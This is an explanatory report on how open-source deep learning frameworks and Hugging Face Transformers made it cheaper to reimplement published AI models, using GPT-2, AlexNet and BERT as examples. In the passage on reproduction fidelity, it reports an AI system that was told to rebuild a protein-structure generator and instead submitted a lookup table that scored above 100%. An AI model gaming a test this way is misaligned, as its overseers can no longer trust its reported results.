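# Open-source deep learning frameworks and the falling cost of reimplementing published AI work

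## What a paper tells you and what you must still build

A deep learning framework is a software library that supplies the code commonly needed to build and train neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots, image generators and most other current AI. Theano, TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX are well-known examples, and all four are free. These frameworks, along with libraries built on them such as Hugging Face Transformers, have reduced the work of reimplementation, which means writing new code for a method from its published description.

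The falling cost of reimplementation matters most when a developer has published some of its work and withheld the rest. In February 2019 OpenAI, the laboratory that later made ChatGPT, announced a text-writing program called GPT-2. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was releasing a technical paper and a much smaller version of the program, but withholding the dataset, the training code and the full trained model because it feared misuse. Critics replied that the precaution was pointless because competent outsiders could rebuild GPT-2 from the paper. Whether they could, and how soon, depends on how much a paper leaves its readers to work out and build themselves.

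### Networks, training and weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes in text, an image or a protein as a list of numbers and applies a long series of multiplications, additions and other simple operations to produce a prediction. The arrangement of those operations is called the architecture, and the adjustable numbers are called weights, or parameters. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Training changes the weights until the predictions are good.

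A very small example shows all of the parts. Karpathy, in *microgpt*, presents 200 lines of Python that train a miniature relative of GPT-2 to invent first names. The training data are about 32,000 real names. The network reads a name letter by letter and at each position gives a probability to each of 27 possible next symbols: the 26 letters and a marker for the start or end of a name. A single number, the loss, measures how bad those predictions are:

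loss = −log(probability given to the correct symbol), averaged over the positions in the name.

A network that gives the correct symbol a probability of 1 has a loss of 0. One that spreads its guesses evenly over 27 symbols has a loss of −log(1/27), about 3.3, which is roughly where the untrained network starts.

Each step of training takes one name, runs the network over it and computes the loss. The program then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Every weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version of the rule,

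new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

After 1,000 such steps, the loss in Karpathy's example falls to about 2.37. At that loss, the program typically gives the correct symbol a probability of about 1 in 11, up from 1 in 27, and it produces plausible inventions such as "kamon" and "karai".

Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses and training does not change, such as the learning rate, the number of layers and the number of training steps. Training produces the weights. Karpathy's toy model has 4,192 of them, and the full GPT-2 has 1.5 billion. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture can run the model without training it, which is why releasing the weights is a separate decision from releasing a paper.

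### What the reader has to supply

*Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) sorts publications into four types by what they provide: a description alone, a description with code, a description with data, or all three. A reader who has only the description must supply seven things.

The first is the model code, which is the architecture written as a program. The second is a way to compute gradients, which the frameworks handle through automatic differentiation, applying the chain rule mechanically to each operation in the program. The third is fast code for graphics chips, which perform many multiplications at once and are used to train almost all large networks. Karpathy says of the 200-line program that "everything else is just efficiency". This is true of the algorithm, but a program that handles one number at a time would be far too slow to train a model of useful size.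 By comparison, Karpathy's llm.c has about 4,000 lines of C and CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its graphics chips. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, reports that it trains the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, in that time and for that price on a server with eight chips. Frameworks provide most of this fast code ready-made.

Frameworks help much less with the data pipeline. Developers must still collect the raw data, filter it, remove duplicates and convert the rest into numbers, and papers often give little detail on how. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe rebuilding GPT-2 at Brown University. The original paper gave "minimal details" on cleaning, so they made their own choices, such as dropping every document shorter than 128 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They asked OpenAI's researchers for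 clarification, without success, and could not find out whether their filters matched OpenAI's.

Hyperparameters raise a similar difficulty. The Brown group took most of theirs from Grover, a similar model whose code was already public. A reader without such a model to copy from has to experiment, which costs money. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that one month-long training run for the full GPT-2 would cost around $50,000 and that trial and error might double the cost.

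The training run comes next, and it can take far more resources than all the earlier steps. Karpathy, quoted by Willison, notes that GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, had nearly the same architecture as GPT-2. Almost the same model code therefore works for both. But OpenAI trained its GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens, while the $20 run used 10 billion to train a network more than a thousand times smaller than the largest GPT-3.

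The last item is a test that the result is right. It needs data the model has not seen in training and the same measure the original developers used. This is easy to get wrong. Connor Leahy, who attempted another rebuild of GPT-2 in 2019, admitted in *Addendum* that he had let training and evaluation data mix, which makes a model look better than it is.

A report that a company "released the code" can mean the code for training a model or only the code for running it. Under *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading releases, full training code should include model construction, the training loop, hyperparameter selection, saving of intermediate weights, and validation and testing. In February 2019, OpenAI published code for generating text with a trained GPT-2 but withheld the code for training one.

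### Four achievements

People who say they have "replicated" a system may mean that they have code that runs, code that is correct, a trained model, or a trained model as good as the original.

Code can run without an error message and still fail to carry out the method in the paper. In ordinary programming a mistake often stops the program, but in deep learning it often does not. Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) says that most of the time a misconfigured network "will train but silently work a bit worse", and it gives several examples of mistakes that don't stop the program. A programmer mirrors the training images but forgets to mirror the labels, and the network still works fairly well because it learns to detect the mirrored images. An off-by-one error lets a text model see the word it is supposed to predict. A programmer means to cap the gradients but caps the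 loss instead, so training ignores the hardest examples.

Two checks catch many bugs. The loss before training should match the value for uniform guessing, as the 3.3 in the names example does, and a correct program should be able to memorise a handful of examples perfectly. Other bugs can survive both checks, and finished code does not prove that a result was reproduced. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, observes that an agent that wrote plausible code and one that reproduced a paper's number can leave identical files behind. Only a record of the run distinguishes them. Of the systems in the survey, 83% come with code and 38% with the random seeds and execution logs that would allow such a check.

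Even with correct code, a user may still have to train the model. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) found that 39% of papers on models for satellite imagery released no weights. About half of that group, 19% of all the papers, did publish code, so a user would have to repeat the training. Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested what this can yield on a small budget in a control experiment for *ReproBAIT*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They ran the original developers' training code for two protein-design tools for 12 hours on a single graphics chip. One tool reached 89% of its published performance, while the other, which was more complex, reached 0%. Nobody had adjusted the second tool's settings for so short a run, so its result is little evidence about the quality of the code, but it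 does show that a person can have the original code and still not get a usable model.

The same code can produce models of very different quality, depending on how much computing is used to train them. Karpathy's nanochat is a complete small chatbot system in about 8,000 lines. Willison (2025) reports in *nanochat* that four hours of training on rented chips, for about $100, produces a model that can just about hold a conversation, and 12 hours produces one slightly better than GPT-2.

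Judging whether a copy is as good as the original requires a measure. A common one for language models is perplexity, the exponential of the loss. It can be read as the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. In *Part 1* (2020), the opening post of a series on training language models, a programmer describes rebuilding the smallest GPT-2 with about an eighth of OpenAI's training steps. The copy was a working language model, but its perplexity on a public collection of web text was worse, at 21 compared with 17 for OpenAI's model.

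Muthupandiyan and colleagues use a more general measure they call reproduction fidelity, which is the copy's score as a percentage of the original's score on the same test. At 100%, the two perform equally well on that test but may differ in every other way. In one of their experiments, an AI system was supposed to rebuild a generator of new protein structures. It instead submitted a lookup table of known structures, which scored above 100% in several attempts.

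Researchers' terms do not match these distinctions exactly. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), the report on the reproducibility programme of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, uses "reproducible" to mean repeating an experiment with the same data and tools, and treats a rewrite of the code as a test of robustness. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) classes the rewrite as "replicability". Edward Raff's *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) uses "independent reproducibility" to mean getting a paper's results without its authors' code. The plainest usage is to call the new code a reimplementation and to call results that agree with the paper's a reproduction, whoever wrote the code.

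### Two measures of delay

Time to code is the time from publication until someone else releases an implementation of the method. Time to an equal model is the time from publication until someone else has a trained model that performs as well. If training is cheap and the data are public, an equal model may follow the code within days. If training takes thousands of chips, the code can still appear soon after publication, but an equal model can take years.

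Both measurements have weaknesses. They rely on public announcements, so a rival laboratory or government that rebuilt a model in secret would have had it earlier than the dates suggest. Time to code measures when code first ran, which may be before it was correct, because a public implementation can contain the silent errors that Karpathy describes. The date of an equal model depends on the choice of test and on how close to the original counts as equal.

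### The argument that withholding is futile

In 2019, critics of OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 argued that the model was easy to rebuild. Gokaslan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to replicate, and countered that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had replicated many of the paper's results. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, called the work "very easily replicable" in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), and so doubted that the delay had been much use. The newest version of the argument concerns coding agents, which are language models that write, run and debug programs over many steps with little supervision. Such agents can rebuild some functions of a tool from its public description when someone supplies the data and the chips, so Muthupandiyan and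 colleagues conclude that withholding code "does not by itself assure control" over the tool's capabilities.

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Developers publish descriptions of their methods.
2. With modern frameworks, a description is enough for a skilled reader to write the code quickly.
3. Code is what stood between that reader and the capability.
4. So withholding code or weights buys little time against a capable actor, meaning a group with skilled engineers and a large computing budget, such as a rival laboratory or a state.

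If a developer withholds only code, the argument depends almost entirely on its first two steps. The third step matters most for withheld weights, because producing them takes data and computing as well as code.

A few years ago, the field's norms called for developers to publish descriptions of their methods. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed machine-learning researchers and found that 84% said authors must share a high-level description of their methods every time, while only 22% said the same of the trained model. But OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained its o1 model to reason at length before answering. Howard suggests that even this kind of secrecy may conceal less than it appears to, because the hard part of a technology is often showing that it can be done at all.

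Scholars disagree about whether a paper's description is enough to reimplement the work. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, accept that highly capable groups could work out the code from the paper. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, point out that researchers often omit details needed for straightforward replication. Raff's attempt to reimplement 255 papers and later trials of coding agents on conference papers provide success rates. The image generators DALL-E and Imagen, and AlphaFold 3, which predicts molecular structures and was first published without its code, provide dates for individual systems. The speed with which Hugging Face Transformers adds new models is weaker evidence on this point, because many of the additions are ports, which translate existing code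 and weights instead of starting from a description.

GPT-3 is the main test of whether code was the obstacle, because training it was so expensive that others could have working code long before they had an equally capable model. The image generators and AlphaFold 3 are also relevant, though curated data may have been a further obstacle for them. Shevlane and Dafoe expect published weights to matter most to people who cannot pay for training, which implies that code is not the only barrier for those people.

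The conclusion depends on what "little time" means. OpenAI said from the start that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but it hoped to limit who did so first and to give the field time for discussion. Whittlestone and Ovadya allow that a delay could make a substantial difference if people use it to build defences. Even Hugh Zhang, whose Gradient article *OpenAI* urged the company to publish, would accept a short gap between paper and code for particularly dangerous work. The actual delays for GPT-2, GPT-3 and the sequence from o1 to DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from China, help show whether there is enough time for these purposes. The conclusion is also restricted to capable actors, and Shevlane and Dafoe object to judging a release by the strongest potential misusers alone, when many others have less talent and less computing power.

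## What Theano, TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX automated

### Derivatives by hand and custom chip code

Until the 2010s, a researcher who designed a new kind of neural network usually also had to work out how to train it. In *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) describe this work as deriving the gradient formulas on paper, coding them, and plugging them into a standard procedure for adjusting the weights. They call it "time consuming and prone to error". Changing the architecture meant redoing part of the work, and training at a useful speed also took custom code for graphics chips.

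AlexNet, an image classifier from the University of Toronto, was built this way. In a 2012 competition to label photographs, its five best guesses missed the correct label 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Most computer-vision researchers then took up neural networks. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report that they wrote their own graphics-chip code for convolution, which slides small filters across an image, and for every other operation in training. Because one chip had only 3 gigabytes of memory, they split the network's 60 million weights between two chips and chose by hand which layers would exchange data. A training run took five to six days.

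Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, adds that Alex Krizhevsky had already written the core of this code for a set of much smaller images. He then spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network. Krizhevsky published the core as a library, *cuda-convnet*, but its project page lists one generation of Nvidia chips as a requirement, and a 2014 update made training faster on a later generation. The exact source code of the 2012 network was not released until March 2025, long after other programmers had recreated AlexNet from the paper.

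A group in Montreal began developing Theano in 2008, and by 2012 it offered an alternative to writing everything by hand. Theano and its successors replaced hand-derived gradient formulas with automatic differentiation.

### Reverse-mode automatic differentiation

One way to get a gradient without deriving formulas is to change one weight slightly, run the network again and measure the change in the loss. This takes at least one extra run per weight, so one training step for AlexNet would need about 60 million runs. A computer-algebra program can instead differentiate the whole network as one formula, but the resulting formula can be exponentially longer than the original.

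Automatic differentiation avoids both problems by working on numbers, one operation at a time. However complicated a program is, it boils down to additions, multiplications, logarithms and other elementary operations whose derivatives are known. The reverse mode, which the frameworks use for training, works as follows:

1. Run the program forwards. Keep every intermediate value and a record of which operation produced it from which inputs.
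2. Start at the loss, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1.
3. Go through the record backwards. At each operation, multiply the gradient that has arrived by the operation's own derivative, and pass the result to its inputs.
4. If a value fed several operations, add up the gradients that come back from them.

A network with two layers and four weights is small enough to work through by hand. Its input is x = 2, and the correct output is 4. The first layer multiplies the input by the weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5 and replaces any negative result with zero, as AlexNet's layers did. The second layer multiplies the results by v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 3 and adds the products. The loss is the squared error. In the table, the forward pass runs down the middle column and the backward pass runs up the right column.

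| Value | Forward pass | Gradient of the loss with respect to this value |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ = w₁x | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| a₂ = w₂x | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 6 × 1 = 6 |
| h₁ = max(0, a₁) | 2 | 2 × v₁ = 2 |
| h₂ = max(0, a₂) | 1 | 2 × v₂ = 6 |
| y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 × (5 − 4) = 2 |
| L = (y − 4)² | 1 | 1 |

The gradient for each weight is the gradient of the value it helped to produce, times the number it multiplied:

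- v₁: 2 × h₁ = 4
- v₂: 2 × h₂ = 2
- w₁: 2 × x = 4
- w₂: 6 × x = 12

Nudging w₂ confirms the last figure. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.501 changes the output to 5.006 and raises the loss from 1 to 1.012, an increase of about 12 times the nudge. A training step with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the four weights to w₁ = 0.96, w₂ = 0.38, v₁ = 0.96 and v₂ = 2.98. The output becomes 4.108, and the loss falls from 1 to about 0.012.

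The example has no weights before x, but in a deeper network x would be the output of an earlier layer and would need a gradient. Because x feeds both a₁ and a₂, the rule for shared values gives it a gradient of 2 × w₁ + 6 × w₂ = 5, and the backward pass would continue to the earlier layer.

The method is cheap because the calculations overlap. The program works out the gradient at y once and uses it for all four weights, and it would do the same for 60 million. Baydin and colleagues give the general bound:

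cost of the gradient ≤ c × cost of computing the loss, with c < 6 and typically between 2 and 3.

The limit on how long reverse mode takes to compute a gradient, relative to the function itself, does not depend on the number of weights. In one test on a function of 50 variables from chemical physics, computing the gradient took 1.96 times as long as the function in reverse mode, and 28.6 times as long by nudging each variable in turn.

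Reverse mode needs extra memory because it has to store the forward pass's intermediate values until the backward pass uses them. In the worst case, storage grows in proportion to the number of operations. *Automatic differentiation in ML* (2018) compares this with forward mode, which computes derivatives alongside the original calculation. Forward mode needs only constant memory, but its running time grows with the number of inputs, so it is too slow for a network with millions of weights.

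Reverse-mode automatic differentiation is older than these frameworks. Baydin and colleagues trace its first published description to 1970 and the first program that applied it automatically to ordinary code to 1980. Backpropagation, the special case for neural networks, became famous in 1986. Yet machine-learning researchers kept deriving gradients for new models by hand for decades, largely unaware of the general tools. The technique had little effect on their daily work until somebody built it into software they wanted to use.

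### Four designs

In Theano, the user describes a calculation before running it. Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues (2016) explain in *Theano* that variables begin as symbols without values. When the user writes an expression such as a matrix product, Theano adds the operation to a graph. A call to its gradient function works backwards through the graph and adds to it the operations that compute the derivatives. Theano then simplifies the graph, removes duplicate work, rearranges steps that would lose numerical precision, and generates C++ code for an ordinary processor or CUDA code for a graphics chip. The user switches between the two by changing one setting. The main drawback is that the graph is fixed before any data arrive, so a loop whose length depends on the data needs a special construct called Scan.

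TensorFlow, which Google released in 2015, also used a graph, but could spread it over many machines. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Barham and colleagues, 2016) describes a problem in Google's previous system, DistBelief, that the new one was meant to fix. DistBelief kept a model's weights on dedicated servers running C++ code. A researcher had to modify that code to try a new optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and most DistBelief users were used to languages such as Python. TensorFlow put the weights, the update rule and the preparation of input data into the graph, so users could add a new optimiser as a few more operations in their own programs. Because the graph records which operations depend on which results, TensorFlow could also place operations on different chips or machines and insert the communication between them.

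PyTorch, which Facebook released in January 2017, removed the separate graph-building stage. *PyTorch* (Paszke, Lerer and colleagues, 2019) describes a model as an ordinary Python program. Each operation runs as soon as Python reaches it, and PyTorch records it for the backward pass. Each run produces a new record, so loops and branches can differ between inputs. The programmer can print any intermediate value or pause the program in a standard debugger.

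Python is a slow language, but this convenience sacrifices little speed because Python only has to queue the operations, which the graphics chip carries out. When Paszke and colleagues traced a common image classifier, the chip took about three times as long to do the work as the processor took to schedule it, so the chip was almost never idle. On six benchmark models, PyTorch was within 17% of the fastest framework. Paszke and colleagues attribute the small gap to the frameworks all passing most of the computation to the same Nvidia libraries. The tests used a single workstation with one graphics chip, so they provide little evidence about training on many machines.

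JAX, from Google, returned to compiling but still let users describe models in ordinary Python. In *Compiling machine learning programs via high-level tracing*, Frostig, Johnson and Leary (2018) observe that most of the heavy computing in machine-learning programs happens in functions that depend only on their inputs and change nothing else. JAX runs such a function once in Python and records the operations on arrays. It passes that record to a compiler called XLA, which merges operations and generates code for the chip. Later calls use the compiled version unless the size or type of an array changes. On three small optimisation problems, the compiled code ran 3, 114 and 153 times as fast as plain Python. On a graphics chip, it was no faster than TensorFlow, taking 41.8 milliseconds per training step compared with TensorFlow's 40.2.

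JAX's other main idea is that its tools take a function and return a new one. If `loss` computes the loss, `grad(loss)` computes its gradient. `jit` returns a compiled version of a function, and `vmap` turns a function written for one example into one that handles a whole batch. The tools can be combined because each accepts the functions the others return. JAX's early documentation applies all three in turn to compute a separate gradient for every training example, whereas normal training computes only one for the whole batch. Johnson (2020), in *JAX*, dates the first public release to December 2018.

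### One attention layer, as an equation and as code

Attention is the central operation of the transformer, the architecture of GPT-2 and most later language models. It lets the model combine information from different tokens in a text. Let X be a table of numbers with one row for each token, and let W_Q, W_K and W_V be three matrices of weights. In its basic form the layer is:

Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K, V = XW_V

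attention(X) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the number of columns in K. The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and multiplying by V uses those numbers to take a weighted average over the tokens. In PyTorch:

```python
from torch import softmax

def attention(X, W_Q, W_K, W_V):
    Q, K, V = X @ W_Q, X @ W_K, X @ W_V
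    S = Q @ K.T / K.shape[1] ** 0.5
    P = softmax(S, dim=1)
    return P @ V
```

The symbol `@` stands for matrix multiplication and `K.T` for Kᵀ. A programmer can convert the function to JAX by importing softmax from `jax.nn` and changing `dim` to `axis`. The function handles one text, and in JAX `vmap(attention, in_axes=(0, None, None, None))` extends it to a batch of texts of equal length, using the same weights for each.

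Someone working as the AlexNet team did would also need the backward pass. Write S for the scaled scores, P for softmax(S), and G for the gradient that arrives at the layer's output. The formulas are:

- gradient for V = PᵀG
- gradient for P = GVᵀ, called D below
- gradient for S = P ∘ (D − r), where ∘ multiplies matching entries and r holds, for each row, the sum of that row of P ∘ D
- gradient for Q = (gradient for S) K / √d
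- gradient for K = (gradient for S)ᵀ Q / √d

Three more formulas give the gradients for the weight matrices, and another gives the gradient for X by adding contributions from Q, K and V. A wrong sign or a missing transpose in any of them could spoil the training. The programmer would also have to rewrite all of it as fast code for the chip. With a framework, the programmer writes only the four lines inside the function, and PyTorch or JAX derives the rest.

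Code with exact gradients can still contain the silent errors that Karpathy describes. A model that predicts the next word, as GPT-2 does, needs an extra line of code in its attention layer to set the score to minus infinity wherever a token would draw on a later one. Without that line, the model can see the words it is supposed to predict during training, and the training loss is misleadingly low.

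### Ready-made parts

Frameworks soon supplied common layers and optimisers as well as gradients. The convolutions that Krizhevsky coded for a particular generation of chips now take one line each, and Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, is a single call in PyTorch. Unusual training methods also came to need little code. Paszke and colleagues train a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fakes and another tries to detect them, in fewer than 20 lines.

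PyTorch also provides a data loader that shuffles examples, groups them into batches and loads them in parallel. The user writes two short functions, one that returns the number of examples and one that fetches a given example. PyTorch handles most memory management too. It counts the references to each array and frees the array as soon as the count reaches zero. Users of Torch7, an older library, used to scatter commands through their programs to free the chip's memory.

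Much of the frameworks' speed comes from lower-level Nvidia libraries. cuDNN contains fast routines for neural-network operations, and cuBLAS contains fast routines for matrix multiplication. Abadi and colleagues note that moving from the second version of cuDNN to the fourth made several popular image models two to four times as fast. Because the frameworks call these libraries, users can get such improvements without rewriting their models.

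Developers training on many chips usually start with data parallelism. Every chip holds a copy of the weights and processes a different part of the batch, and the software averages the gradients before each update so that the copies stay identical. TensorFlow was built for clusters from the start, and Abadi and colleagues report efficient training on hundreds of servers. Frostig and colleagues found that a training step in JAX sped up almost in proportion to the number of cores, from one to eight, on Google's AI chips. In late 2019, PyTorch's developers still listed better tools for data parallelism, and for splitting one model across several machines, as future work. A group rebuilding a very large model at that time had to do more of this engineering itself than it would today.

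### Standardisation and PyTorch's lead

In *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI*, Langenkamp and Yue (2022) studied how the field has been affected by nearly everyone using the same free tools. According to a summary by Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell, the research combined case studies with interviews of 23 practitioners, all of whom used PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX. It found that the software standardises how people build models, speeds up experiments, and creates communities in which users become contributors.

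In 2016 at least five deep learning frameworks had large shares of the market, and by 2022 practitioners in the West had settled on three. Those three also grew more alike. Interviewees had found TensorFlow's separate graph stage counter-intuitive and moved to PyTorch, and TensorFlow 2.0 then adopted PyTorch's style. This convergence makes papers easier to follow for anyone rebuilding a published method, because a phrase such as "trained with Adam" refers to code that the reader already has. Brookings' *How open-source software shapes AI policy* points out that even small differences in how people implement an algorithm can change the results, and that using the same public code removes much of this uncertainty.

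The interviews are good evidence of how practitioners experience the tools, but they cannot show how many weeks a framework saves or separate its effect from that of the cheaper, better chips that arrived over the same years. The sample was small and included no one who worked outside the three main frameworks, so there was no comparison group. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that they did not measure one of the effects they describe, the jobs that people find through these communities.

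Some companies that withhold some of their models also pay for software that makes models easier to rebuild. Chen, Wan and colleagues found in *Understanding the OSS Communities of Deep Learning Frameworks* that Meta (formerly Facebook) employed 64.4% of PyTorch's developers, and Google 56.1% of TensorFlow's. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell give several business reasons for this funding, including recruitment, influence over the direction of the field, and improvements that the companies can use in their own products. A company gets these benefits whether or not it publishes a particular model, so withholding one gives it little reason to stop funding the framework.

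Theano's development ended in 2017, according to *Unveiling the frontiers of deep learning* (2023). PyTorch now has a large lead among researchers. In June 2022 it accounted for 62% of the public implementations of papers tracked by the website Papers with Code, against 7% for TensorFlow and 1% for JAX. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell thought the JAX figure was too low, since Google's DeepMind laboratory had publicly adopted JAX. For 2026, daily.dev's *PyTorch vs TensorFlow*, which summarises a guide by the software company JetBrains, reports that PyTorch is used in 85% of deep learning papers and more than 220,000 models on the Hugging Face website. The 62% and 85% figures may count different things, so the gap between them is not a reliable measure of growth.

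TensorFlow is still common on phones and in business, where companies have systems built on it. In a vote reported by IT Brand Pulse's *Brand Leader Report AI Model Development Frameworks March 2026* (2026), it finished six points ahead of PyTorch overall, though voters chose PyTorch as the leader in innovation by 45% to 30%. A brand vote is weak evidence of what people use to rebuild research. New investment seems to be going elsewhere. Uvik's *PyTorch vs TensorFlow in 2026*, a vendor's guide, says Google's priority has shifted to JAX, and Hugging Face Transformers has dropped both TensorFlow and Flax, a library built on JAX. Someone who writes a new method in PyTorch today can expect most researchers to be able to run it unchanged.

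### What frameworks leave undone

A framework can run a method only after someone has specified it completely, and papers often leave out details. In the AlexNet paper, for example, Krizhevsky and colleagues checked one of their techniques on a smaller network, but wrote in a footnote that they lacked the space to describe that network in detail. They referred readers to the code, so anyone who had only the paper would have had to guess the missing details.

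Frameworks fill many such gaps with default values, which is convenient but can hide differences between implementations. For example, PyTorch's standard linear layer with d inputs and d outputs draws its random starting weights from between −1/√d and 1/√d. The equivalent layer in Keras, a library often used with TensorFlow, uses a range about 1.7 times as wide. Two programmers following the same paper could therefore write what looks like the same layer but start training with weights drawn from different ranges. This often doesn't affect the final model, but sometimes it does, and unstated details are a recurring reason why attempts to reproduce conference papers fail.

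Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell explain that data work has resisted standardisation because its steps, though fewer than those of differentiation, vary greatly from one dataset to the next. The many tedious steps of differentiation are nearly the same for every model, so one piece of software could serve everybody. PyTorch's data loader delivers documents in shuffled batches but does not help users decide which documents to include. The Brown University group had to decide that for itself when it rebuilt GPT-2. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), based on interviews with 18 machine-learning engineers, reports much the same division of labour, listing data preparation and experimentation among the main stages of their work. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell also expected companies to keep the tools for the very largest datasets to themselves.

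Debugging gets harder as training runs grow. On one machine, a programmer can stop a PyTorch program, inspect the numbers and start again within minutes. Frameworks offer some protection for long runs on many machines. TensorFlow's training graphs, for instance, can include a part that saves the weights at intervals, so that a crash loses hours of work instead of weeks. But if the loss starts to climb in the third week, the cause could be a bug, a learning rate that is too high or a bad stretch of data, and the programmer cannot tell which from the saved weights. A small test run takes little compute but may not reproduce the fault, and a large one ties up expensive chips that the training needs.

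## Hugging Face Transformers and the porting of new models

Hugging Face Transformers is a free library built on PyTorch that supplies whole models, rather than the parts of a neural network that a framework supplies. A user types a model's name, and the library downloads the weights and runs them with code that somebody has already written and checked. Much of that code comes from ports, which translate a developer's released code and weights. The library began as a port of a single model.

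### BERT in PyTorch

Google described that model, BERT, in a paper in October 2018. BERT fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. Google hid 15% of the words in Wikipedia and a collection of books and trained a transformer to guess them. Other people could then fine-tune BERT (train it a little further on a small set of examples) to answer questions or classify sentences. In the paper, Google promised to release the code and weights by the end of that month.

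Some programmers worked from the paper alone. One created a repository for a PyTorch version of BERT on 15 October, about two weeks before Google released its own code, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Google AI 2018 BERT pytorch implementation*. The programmer warned in the package's PyPI description, *Google AI 2018 BERT pytorch implementation*, that the code was "not verified yet". Users also had to supply their own text and train the model themselves.

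Hugging Face, then a New York start-up, took about three days to port Google's BERT to PyTorch, counting from its first copy of Google's code. *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018), dated Friday 2 November, said that Google had published its TensorFlow code and trained weights that week. The file dates in Hugging Face's *PyTorch implementation of Google AI's BERT* (2018) show that its programmers switched to Google's full code on 31 October and had a script for converting the weights by 2 November. By 3 November they had compared the two versions and adapted Google's fine-tuning examples. On 5 November Google added a notice to its own code's page, now headed *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), saying that the PyTorch version could load Google's weights and reproduce Google's results.

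The PyTorch port of BERT performed as well as Google's original. According to the *PyTorch Pretrained Bert* page on PyPI, the two versions' internal values differed with a standard deviation of less than 0.000001. After the same fine-tuning on SQuAD, a Stanford question-answering test, the smaller BERT scored 88.5 in PyTorch and 88.4 in Google's example.

Hugging Face's PyTorch port of BERT let people use and adapt the model, but left out the two scripts for training it from scratch. That training had taken Google four days on 4 to 16 Cloud TPUs, the AI chips it rents out, and PyTorch did not yet support those chips.

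According to PyTorch's page on the library, Hugging Face soon added other models, including OpenAI's GPT and GPT-2, and renamed the package PyTorch-Transformers. It later shortened the name to Transformers. The library's paper, *Transformers* (2019), credits more than 400 outside contributors.

### How a port works

The instructions in Hugging Face's *Legacy model contribution* assume that the contributor can install the original code and load the original weights. The contributor starts by getting one prediction out of the original and following the calculation through its code. The functions that this prediction uses are probably the only ones that need translating. The rest of the work goes roughly as follows:

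1. Write a configuration, which records settings such as the number of layers and their width.
2. Write the model file, which is the architecture in PyTorch. A command generates a first draft from a similar model in the library, and the contributor changes whatever differs.
3. Convert the weights by giving each array of numbers the name that the new code expects, and rearranging the array if necessary.
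4. Feed the same input to both versions and compare the outputs. They should agree to within 0.001.
5. Add the tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens and replaces each with a number. For the same text it must return exactly the same numbers as the original.
6. Add automated tests and documentation, and upload the converted weights.

BERT shows why the third step needs care. The matrix W_Q of the first attention layer has a name ending in `layer_0/attention/self/query/kernel` in Google's file and is named `layer.0.attention.self.query.weight` in the PyTorch version. TensorFlow stores such a matrix with a row for each input, while PyTorch uses a row for each output, so the script also has to swap rows and columns. The script checks that every array has the expected shape, which catches many mistakes, but it cannot catch a forgotten swap here because this matrix is 768 by 768 in the smaller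 BERT.

A contributor can catch errors in a ported model by comparing its outputs with those of the original. Two correct versions rarely agree to the last digit, because different software may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, so the comparison allows a small tolerance. If the gap is larger, the contributor compares the results layer by layer, starting with the first, to find where they diverge. Hugging Face lists common causes, such as a missing layer, an offset in the numbering of positions, or a failure to switch off dropout, which randomly zeroes some values during training. The library's maintainers have also built a tool that records every layer's inputs and outputs for this comparison.

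A developer porting a model can compare the new code's outputs with the original's, which reveals most mistakes in the forward calculation within seconds. Someone rebuilding a model from a paper lacks this check against the silent errors that Karpathy describes. They must wait until after training, and can then compare only their scores with the paper's. A disappointing score could come from a bug, different data or a poor learning rate.

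Porting also takes very little computing power. Hugging Face advises contributors to first compare the original and ported code on a CPU, using the smallest available version of the model. If the developer has released only a very large version, contributors can create a small model with the same architecture and random weights, then check that both versions of the code produce the same outputs with those weights.

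### One model, one file

Programmers usually write a function once and call it wherever they need it. The maintainers of Transformers chose to repeat code instead, so that a reader can follow all of a model's logic in a single file. One four-line function, which helps encode the positions of tokens, appears in more than 70 model files, according to Hugging Face's *Maintain the unmaintainable* (2025).

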